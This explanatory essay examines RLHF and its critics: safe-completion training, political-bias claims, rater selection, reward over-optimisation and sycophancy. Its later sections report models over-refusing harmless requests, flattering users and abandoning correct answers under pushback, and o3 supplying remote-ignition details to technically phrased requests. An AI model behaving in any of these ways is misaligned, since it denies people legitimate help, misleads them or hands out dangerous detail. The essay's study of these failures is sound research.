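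Anthropic found that such data greatly reduced harm, while the Harvard researchers found almost no reduction in toxicity, but they measured quite different things. Anthropic's raters tried to provoke a model in conversation, and agreeing to help with a robbery would count as harmful even if the answer was polite. The toxicity detector scored only the language of a sentence the model had continued. Anthropic's main models were also much larger, at 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had warned that results from small models alone could mislead. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expect larger models to show the same trends but did not test any.

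### From refusals to partial answers

By 2023, commercial developers were training their models to refuse some requests. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), the company's policy on illegal activity when GPT-4 launched was essentially all or nothing. The model was supposed to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did, and to answer all others in full.

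This caused two kinds of error. A model could refuse a legitimate question because it resembled a dangerous one (researchers call this over-refusal), or give dangerous details to anyone who phrased a request innocently. The paper has an example from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. o3 gave specifications for a circuit to ignite a firework compound from a distance when the request used technical language, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Its training had taught it to judge the apparent intention behind a request more than the danger of the answer.

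OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is to judge the answer. During reinforcement learning, one score between 0 and 1 measures how well an answer complies with OpenAI's written safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

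reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how thieves break into a particular model of car. With invented scores, the calculation could look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a few steps left vague | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| General overview, with advice on protecting the car | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

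Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a safe but useless answer scores low. A partial answer is often the best strategy. OpenAI changed its policy to match, so the test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods, but it should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm.

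To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the versions' answers to requests about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, with the rest tied. In the automatic grading, however, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though these answers were probably less serious.

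GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points for ambiguous requests and 10 points for malicious ones. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI chose the prompts and the grading for all of these tests.

Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Under its own, more conservative method, the model still refuses but explains why and offers something constructive.

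These changes make the 2022 view harder to defend as first stated. A model that gives the safe part of an answer both prevents harm and helps the user, and a single reward trains it to do both. Human raters also play a smaller role than they did, because a written policy now defines what is unsafe and models apply it.

### Toxic, dangerous, sensitive and partisan content

"Harmful" covers several kinds of content, and people who argue about RLHF often have different ones in mind. An insult aimed at an ethnic group is toxic. Instructions for robbing a bank are dangerous, even if they are polite. Confident advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine is sensitive because it can do serious damage if it's wrong, even though it is neither rude nor criminal. A polite essay urging people to vote for one party is partisan, but it needn't be toxic, dangerous or sensitive in that way.

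Developers have often combined these categories. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for a model that judges harmfulness. The model checks whether an answer is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. These criteria don't cover the partisan essay. The model then gives a single yes or no, so the insult, the robbery plan and the medical advice would all get the same "yes", and a reward based on it could not distinguish them.

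OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT's raters included politics. It defined sensitive text as anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, "whether by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental, political, etc." Raters marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as having sensitive content, but we can't tell from that figure how many were political. OpenAI's 2025 safety experiments used narrower categories (illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information) and had none for politics. More than half of the roughly 9,000 prompts concerned illegal activity.

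Training against one kind of content could still affect another. Suppose that most of the abusive posts about immigration in the training data also argue for tighter borders. If raters mark those posts down for the abuse, the reward model might learn to mark down arguments for tighter borders too, even polite ones. Ouyang and colleagues cite a similar case from earlier research, in which efforts to reduce toxicity unintentionally made language models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated those groups with toxic language.

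### Whether judging offence is political

Critics can object that the separation isn't this clear, because deciding what counts as offensive is political. People disagree about whether a joke about religion is an insult or fair satire, and about whether some claims about sex differences are prejudice or biology. Even the technical-sounding label "denigrates a protected class" requires deciding which groups deserve protection. OpenAI also chose its raters partly by how well their judgements of sensitive speech matched its researchers' judgements, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. This made people with a very different sense of what was offensive less likely to be hired.

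Defenders of this view reply that most people agree about many cases. Hardly anyone in any party wants a chatbot to help plan a bank robbery or to abuse a user who asks about the weather. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the outside reviewers used their own judgement, and their verdicts were consistent with those of automatic graders applying the company's policy. This is decent evidence of shared standards, but only for illegal activity, where we would expect people to agree.

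Agreement rates in the older projects are less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But those comparisons covered helpfulness as well as harm, and two answers to the same request are often so similar that disagreement means little. People can agree that both answers are acceptable and still differ over which is better. InstructGPT raters whom OpenAI had not screened agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for screened raters. Screening evidently didn't produce the agreement on ordinary requests, though it could matter more on the few sensitive ones.

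Both sides are right about different cases. When a community is divided over whether something is offensive, a developer who trains a model to avoid it has taken a position, even if the developer only meant to prevent harm. But that doesn't make all harmlessness training political in any useful sense. If every value judgement counts as politics, so does the judgement that a letter of condolence should be gentle, and the word "politics" no longer distinguishes this view of RLHF from any other.

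A narrower charge is that developers enforce a rule about offence more strictly for one side. Researchers can test this by changing only the target of a request. If a model writes a joke about one party's voters but refuses to write the same joke about the other's, it is treating the parties unequally. A model that refuses both requests may be annoying, but it isn't favouring either party.

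## The view that human feedback is political

In *Danger in the Machine*, David Rozado (2023) tested whether OpenAI's content moderation system, a model that flags hateful text so that an application can block it, treated the parties unequally. He combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make insults about many groups. In January 2023 the system flagged insults to Democrats more often than identical insults to Republicans, and insults to liberals more often than insults to conservatives. But the system is separate from ChatGPT and had its own training, so we can't infer from the result what raters taught ChatGPT.

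People who call human feedback political usually make one of two claims. The partisan claim is that companies or their raters push models towards one side, in most versions the left. The structural claim is that choosing the raters and writing their rules is an exercise of power, whichever side benefits. A model that treated both parties alike would be strong evidence against the partisan claim but not against the structural one, because somebody would still have decided what treating them alike means.

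### The partisan claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned about political control of AI within a week of ChatGPT's release. He tweeted that "censorship pressure" on AI, and the backlash against it, would "define the next century of civilization". Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) quoted the tweet and agreed that a fight was coming, but described ChatGPT itself as "controversy minimizing". On this reading, OpenAI mostly wanted to avoid trouble, partly for commercial reasons, and any bias might come from the training data rather than from its makers' opinions.

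Users soon found examples that looked partisan. The psychologist Jordan Peterson asked ChatGPT to say positive things about Joe Biden and then about Donald Trump, and showed that the passage about Biden was longer. When Lex Fridman raised this in his March 2023 interview, Sam Altman replied that such models are bad at counting characters, but also said that he was not proud of ChatGPT's bias at launch and that GPT-4 was much better. Asked whether a company's employees can affect a system's bias, he answered "100%", according to The Singju Post's transcript, and said OpenAI tried to avoid the "SF groupthink bubble". He acknowledged that employees have influence, but did not say that OpenAI had planned the bias.

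The journalist Matt Taibbi suspects something closer to a plan. In Racket News' *Humans, Unite*, he writes that chatbots are creating "an endless yin-yang of political orthodoxy" by policing what people see and producing huge quantities of "correct" content. He traces this to centre-left politicians' long interest in automating control over information, and to the NGOs, media-scoring companies and speech laws of the past decade. If he is right about that history, it could affect a chatbot through the choice of news sources and the use of filters just as well as through human feedback.

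The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, also objects mainly to the sources chatbots use. Its president, David Bozell, told Fox News that chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral", and his colleague Dan Schneider said that they "disproportionately rely on left-wing media". Fox's main example was a question about recent developments in the Senate campaign of Graham Platner, a Maine Democrat. Three chatbots gave little or no space to offensive posts he had once written on Reddit. That could reflect a preference the models learned from raters, but it could equally reflect which articles a search returned that day.

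Rozado connects the complaint to human feedback. After finding that ChatGPT's answers to political questionnaires leaned left, he listed several possible causes. The training text might be dominated by news media, universities and other institutions whose staff mostly lean left. The people rating answers might have favoured their own side, or their instructions might have been slanted. He also mentioned decisions by ChatGPT's designers, intentional or not. He did not claim to know which was responsible.

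### What RightWingGPT demonstrated

Rozado's best-known contribution is a model he built himself and half-jokingly called RightWingGPT. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he explained that he wanted an OpenAI model to show "right-leaning political biases, the opposite of the biases manifested by ChatGPT".

Rozado began with a GPT model closely related to ChatGPT and trained it on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects. He chose the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another model reworded the questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing. When he gave the finished model political tests not used in training, it consistently chose right-of-centre answers.

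Researchers at Brown University later tuned models to lean left or right. According to Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024), they used right-leaning material from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and left-leaning material from political discussions on Reddit. They measured the results with a political questionnaire and scores from a GPT model.

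These projects show that giving a model a political slant is easy. Rozado's 578 original examples amount to less than 5% of the example answers OpenAI used for InstructGPT, though he trained on nothing else, and the same examples might have had less effect in a large mixture. This supports the partisan claim in one respect, because a developer with an agenda would not need much political data, and an outsider might easily overlook it. But the projects cannot show that anyone at OpenAI did this. RightWingGPT also learned by imitating example answers, with no rankings or reward model, so it is evidence of what post-training can do but not of what RLHF did.

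In a later study of many chatbots, Rozado found no evidence that companies deliberately build political preferences into their models, The Decoder reported. He thought that a political lean appearing after pretraining could be an unintended result of the instructions to raters, or of cultural norms, though he found it remarkable that models from different organisations leaned the same way. This leaves a milder partisan claim, that the feedback favours one side without anyone having planned it.

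### How training against hate could favour one side

In *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023), John-Clark Levin suggested how such an accident could happen. The article appeared in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, though Levin describes himself as only a friendly critic of conservatism. He accepted that ChatGPT leaned left at its release. For instance, it wrote an admiring poem about Biden but refused to write one about Trump. By June 2023 it would write the Trump poem, and Levin considered the remaining skew very mild.

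His explanation begins with the effort to keep ChatGPT from producing hateful text. On the public internet, he argued, far-right writers often use slurs and open threats to show their commitment, and mix these with praise of Trump and links to mainstream conservative websites. Far-left writers tend to use more guarded language. Training the model against abuse would then also affect how it treats polite conservative arguments, such as the one for tighter borders, while equally extreme left-wing writing would contain less abuse for the model to detect.

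This account is plausible and would explain a political lean that no one wanted, but the evidence for it is thin. Levin relied mainly on ChatGPT's own explanation of why it refused to write the poem, which was that it had learned to avoid hate speech and that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech". A chatbot has no access to its training records, and it will produce a reasonable-sounding explanation whether or not it is true. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the data on hateful content, then compare its answers to polite political requests.

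Levin also doubted that the raters could have passed on left-wing views. He wrote that most were Kenyan workers paid as little as $1.32 an hour, who were busy trying to stop the model from advocating atrocities and could not have taught it fine points of progressive theory. His description doesn't match what OpenAI reported about InstructGPT, whose raters lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, though ChatGPT may have had different raters. His argument also assumes that raters reward only opinions they hold themselves, but workers who need the job have a reason to reward whatever their employer seems to want.

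### The structural claim

In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that feedback has improved language models in various ways. They object to the idea that it aligns models with human values, since there is no single set of values for a model to learn. So they ask which humans supply the preferences. Anyone who rates answers for a living needs certain skills, suitable equipment and the opportunity to get such work, so even raters from all over the world don't represent the world's population. They also have an incentive to set aside the norms they grew up with and submit the ratings that a Western, usually American, employer would expect.

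In their view, models trained in this way favour the values and way of speaking of the dominant groups that build them. Other people then absorb these through daily use, without anyone forcing them to. The training also fixes norms at one moment, although societies go on arguing about them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that companies keep their criteria vague, seldom tell users who supplied the preferences, and keep changing their models, so outsiders can hardly study what the feedback did.

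These critics fault Anthropic for letting raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because this avoids committing to a standard. Yet a company that wrote a precise standard would be imposing its own values more directly. They propose a larger role for democratic institutions, and smaller models for limited purposes that suit local needs, because they don't expect a training method to settle the matter. This position is coherent, but it means that no general-purpose chatbot could satisfy them, whatever its raters were like. Evidence about raters can show how much power a company has and how the company uses it, but it can't show that the company has none.

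The amount of power also depends on how many companies have it. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* distinguishes the worry that chatbots may subtly nudge users towards a worldview from the worry that they may narrow the range of acceptable opinion by telling millions of people that certain subjects are off limits. Both problems are worse if a handful of companies serve nearly everyone, because a user who dislikes one company's rules has few others to turn to.

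Altman conceded much of this. He told Fridman that when people in AI talk about aligning a system to human values, "there's like a hidden asterisk", meaning the values the speaker approves of. His ideal was something like a constitutional convention, in which everyone on earth would debate the limits and accept a compromise. He admitted this was impractical. He also did not think OpenAI could hand the decision to a body such as the United Nations, because the company knew more about what was coming and would be responsible if the system failed. He thought most people really want a model trained to "the worldview they subscribe to".

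### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

Ouyang and colleagues discussed the structural issue in 2022, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" They did not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right people to set a model's preferences. They thought it was impossible to train a system that suits everyone, or whose compromises everyone would endorse.

The paper describes the raters in unusual detail. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Only 19 of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary background survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The survey results do not include their politics. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most of the comparisons, so it often could not tell which answers the raters would have disagreed about.

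Besides agreeing with OpenAI's researchers about sensitive speech, candidates had to do well on three other measures before they could produce training data:

- They ranked several answers to customers' prompts, which the researchers had also ranked. The rough cutoff was again 75% agreement.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff at 6.
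- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to assemble a team with wide coverage.

All of these measures except the last compared candidates with OpenAI's staff or relied on the staff's judgement. The successful candidates may have come from several continents, but their idea of a good answer was fairly close to that of a research team in San Francisco. For most prompts this is harmless and even desirable, because agreeing with the researchers about which summary of an article is better is mainly a sign of competence. On a question about abortion, agreement might instead reflect shared political views.

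The customers who supplied most of the prompts did not represent the public either. For most of the project, people had to join a waiting list to use OpenAI's models, and the list began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this skewed the eventual group of users towards their own networks.

A year later OpenAI had not worked out how to choose raters. "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters," Altman told Fridman. He said choosing them was the part of the process OpenAI understood least, and that the company did not yet have a way to check that its sample was representative or to use different raters for different places.

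### Whether other raters would have chosen differently

OpenAI's second, unscreened group of raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This suggests that the screening had not picked out people with unusual tastes.

The result is evidence against the idea that InstructGPT reflects the quirks of 40 hand-picked people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the public would have made the same choices. The second group came from the same vendors as the first, so it excluded everyone who does not take this kind of work. Its members were also comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, which often failed to answer, and people will prefer the model that answers whatever their politics.

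An average can also hide disagreement on a small number of prompts. Suppose that 2% of comparisons are political, and that two groups of raters agree on 73% of the ordinary comparisons but on only 30% of the political ones. These figures are invented. Their overall agreement would be

0.98 × 73% + 0.02 × 30% = 72.1%

This is less than one point below the 73% agreement rate among OpenAI's screened raters, which had a margin of error of 1.5 points. Two groups could therefore disagree badly about politics without visibly changing the overall agreement rate. Ouyang and colleagues called their experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

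### How training can enlarge a majority

Even if a company found raters who mirrored the public exactly, training could still make the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of them preferred.

Take a contested question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model learns to predict this, so it needs a gap between the two scores that gives A a 60% chance of winning. The loss that it minimises, averaged over the raters, is

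−0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d)

where d is A's score minus B's. This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

The language model then trains on these scores, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the model starts out giving each answer 50% of the time, the ideal solution has odds of exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β, in favor of A. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives answer A 60% of the time, as often as the raters would choose it. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

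| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

These values of β are only illustrative. The effect depends on β relative to the scale of the rewards, which differs between projects, and real training only approximates the ideal solution. But in general, a β below 1 on this scale makes the model exaggerate the raters' majority. A low β can also override the starting model's preference. If the model initially gave answer A only 30% of the time, the same 60% majority would raise that to 96% with β at 0.1.

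The effect would enlarge a conservative majority among raters as much as a liberal one. It supports the structural claim because it makes the choice of raters matter more. Replacing a few raters could turn a 55% preference for A into a 55% preference for B, and with a low β the model would switch from usually answering A to usually answering B.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers could give more weight to the members of a minority when a text particularly affects them, or train models that different groups can adjust to their own values. Both remedies raise further political questions. Someone must decide which groups get the extra weight. If every group has its own model, people may hear mostly what they already believe, which is why Rozado thought customised systems could increase polarisation.

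Written instructions can also change the outcome. Suppose a third answer, C, explains both positions and endorses neither. Without instructions, committed raters on each side might still put their own side's answer first. If the instructions are to prefer balanced answers and most raters comply, C wins, whatever the raters' politics. In that case, the people who write the instructions have more influence than the majority of raters does.

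### The rules that developers write

On 16 February 2023, after weeks of complaints about ChatGPT's politics, OpenAI published part of its instructions for raters, whom it called reviewers. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company said that its guidelines told reviewers not to "favor any political group", and it called biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". Some guidance was specific, such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content, and some was broad, such as advice to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI's staff met the reviewers weekly to answer questions.

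The document dated from July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) described a section on what to do if a user raises a "culture war" topic such as abortion, homosexuality or transgender rights. ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels if asked. It was not supposed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

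Reviewers used these rules to rate the model's answers. The rules are good evidence that OpenAI did not ask reviewers to favour the left, but weaker evidence about what reviewers did, because OpenAI published the rules but not the ratings. Rozado's questionnaires suggest that something in the process did not work as OpenAI said it intended.

The rules also show why neutrality is hard to write down. Few people would object to an exception for genocide, but "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" requires someone to decide which topics are controversial, and people on opposite sides disagree about that. OpenAI has since changed its position on avoidance. Its 2025 rules describe refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

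**The Model Spec.** Those newer rules belong to a long public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI intended the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), as a guide for the researchers and labelers who create data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft in that form, although parts came from documents it had used. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

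By the following year, the document covered other training as well as human feedback. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it was training its models to follow the principles, but that the models in use did not yet fully reflect them. The document therefore describes a target for the finished product. One of its stated aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which fits the early view of ChatGPT as a system designed to minimise controversy.

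The default on politics is objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Users and developers can override many of the document's defaults, so someone can get a one-sided speech for a debating contest. A separate rule forbids helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

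OpenAI has also asked the public about the rules. It surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025), found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed. This partly answers the structural claim by giving outsiders a say, but the company still chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

The more practical weakness is that feedback can teach a model something the rules forbid. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written specifications, describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered people excessively. A rule of political neutrality could fail in the same way if raters or users consistently reward answers that take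 their side.

Anthropic relies less on instructions to human raters. It has a constitution that sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues, and to stay accurate when the facts are politically awkward. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

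Anthropic has Claude models write training examples based on the constitution and rank possible answers according to it. This reduces the influence of individual raters, who no longer decide, for example, which answer about gun control is fairer. It also strengthens the structural claim, because a small group at one company writes the standard and a model applies it to far more answers than any group of raters could read.

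### The rules that governments write

Governments have begun to set political requirements of their own. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

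The order covers only finished products that the federal government buys. It doesn't regulate whom a company hires as raters or what the company asks them. It could still influence training indirectly, since a company may prefer to sell one model to everyone rather than maintain a special version for the government. The order also lets vendors show compliance with documents such as a model's specifications and evaluations, which gives them a reason to write such rules down.

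Supporters see the order as a correction to the bias that Rozado and others reported. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour, and gives no matching example from the right. People who think that models lean left will find this reasonable, while others will see a government using its purchasing power to move models towards its own position. The structural claim applies either way, because the order shifts some of the power to define neutrality from companies to the state.

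China's rules go further. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. These rules require providers to favor one political system, so in this case the partisan claim describes what the government demands.

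The Measures apply to every stage, including human feedback. They set requirements for training data, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment. Developers who use people to label data must write clear and specific labeling rules, train the labelers and check samples of their work. A Chinese developer that uses RLHF therefore has a legal duty to supervise its raters, under rules consistent with the political requirements.

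Even so, the law doesn't specify how a company must get its chatbot to comply. The company can have raters mark down forbidden answers, remove the relevant material from the pretraining text, or add a filter that blocks answers after the model has written them. When a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the refusal alone doesn't show which method caused it. To find out, a researcher would need to run the model without any filter and compare it with its base model.

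## The view that human feedback rewards whatever raters approve of

Government or company rules can change a model through human feedback only if they change which answers score highly, and the same is true of a developer's wish to help users or prevent abuse. The most deflationary view of RLHF therefore holds that the target of training is predicted approval, not following instructions or politics. A tuned model does what users ask because raters usually liked answers that did so. In the same way, it picks up other habits that raters liked, whether or not anyone meant to teach them.

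If raters always approved of the most useful answers, the view would be true but uninteresting. People who hold it think that what raters approve of differs from what is useful often and predictably enough to explain some of the best-known faults of chatbots.

### From a user's wish to a score

In training, raters choose the response they guess a user would want, and a reward model estimates which response raters would choose. The language model trains only on that estimate.

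Raters can guess wrongly, or lack the knowledge to judge. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth, but a rater without medical training can only tell whether the answer sounds right. Ouyang and colleagues generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons that needed expertise they didn't have. That avoids some bad judgements, but it relies on raters noticing when they don't know enough to judge.

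The reward model adds errors of its own. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models usually predict at most 60% to 75% of raters' choices on comparisons kept out of training. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because raters disagree, and the paper calls for research into how much.

Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem objective mismatch. They took the term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to choose actions, but more accurate predictions don't always lead to better actions. In RLHF, developers train the reward model to agree with raters, train the language model to increase the reward, and judge the result with separate tests. They tend to assume that a higher reward means a better model, though nobody has proved this.

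The paper blames this mismatch for ChatGPT's wordiness, hedging, self-doubt and repeated phrases. It also cites Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. But it is a position paper without experiments, so it can't show how much the reward model contributed to each fault. In his later textbook, Lambert says it is inaccurate to blame such refusals on the training method alone, because the developers' guidelines for the data also set how cautious the model should be.

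### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF researchers call this over-optimisation. As training pushes the predicted score up, the quality the score is supposed to measure rises for a while and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI tested how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the quality of its answers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose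 at first and later declined.

One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in the gold score closely followed the formula

gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β (not the β in the KL penalty) describes how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher predicted score.

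Random error explains part of this. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve and both average zero, then

expected quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Picking the top scorer partly means picking the luckiest error. However, this kind of error only slows the improvement and can't make quality fall. Since Gao and colleagues saw it fall, the errors must sometimes behave differently. They might, for example, be larger for unusual answers unlike any that the reward model trained on.

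Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty gave no measurable improvement over stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

Adding more data improves results slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that the language model is also allowed to move further from its starting point. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about a quarter.

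Both experiments measure how well a reward model copies its source of labels. They treat that source as correct by definition, so they can't detect the raters' own mistakes. If raters like flattery, more comparisons will only train the reward model to reward flattery more accurately.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the fault that best fits this view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most. In another test, the assistant went along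 with a user who credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, although it could name the real author when asked.

These tests establish the behaviour but not its cause. To see whether raters had encouraged it, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

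The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, usually scored the correction higher too, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

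The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. But the comparison was uneven, because people had written the corrections, while the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model may have been rewarding fuller, better-written answers as much as agreement.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but choosing the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made two kinds less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

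*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Meta, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. The study used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons. In the first, Anthropic's crowd workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In the second, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted on answers to their own questions. The third, Community Alignment, contained choices collected from people in five countries to study differences in values. The last two columns of the table cover two kinds of claim by the user. They give the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

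| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on contested moral claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, depends on how the comparisons were collected, and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple claim that raters love flattery. However, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement even when the user's moral claim was invalid.

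A weak preference in the data could still have a strong effect on a model. Anthropic's raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties, and training with a weak KL penalty can amplify that preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human comparisons, so their results can't show how much of the preference a trained model would keep.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

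On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

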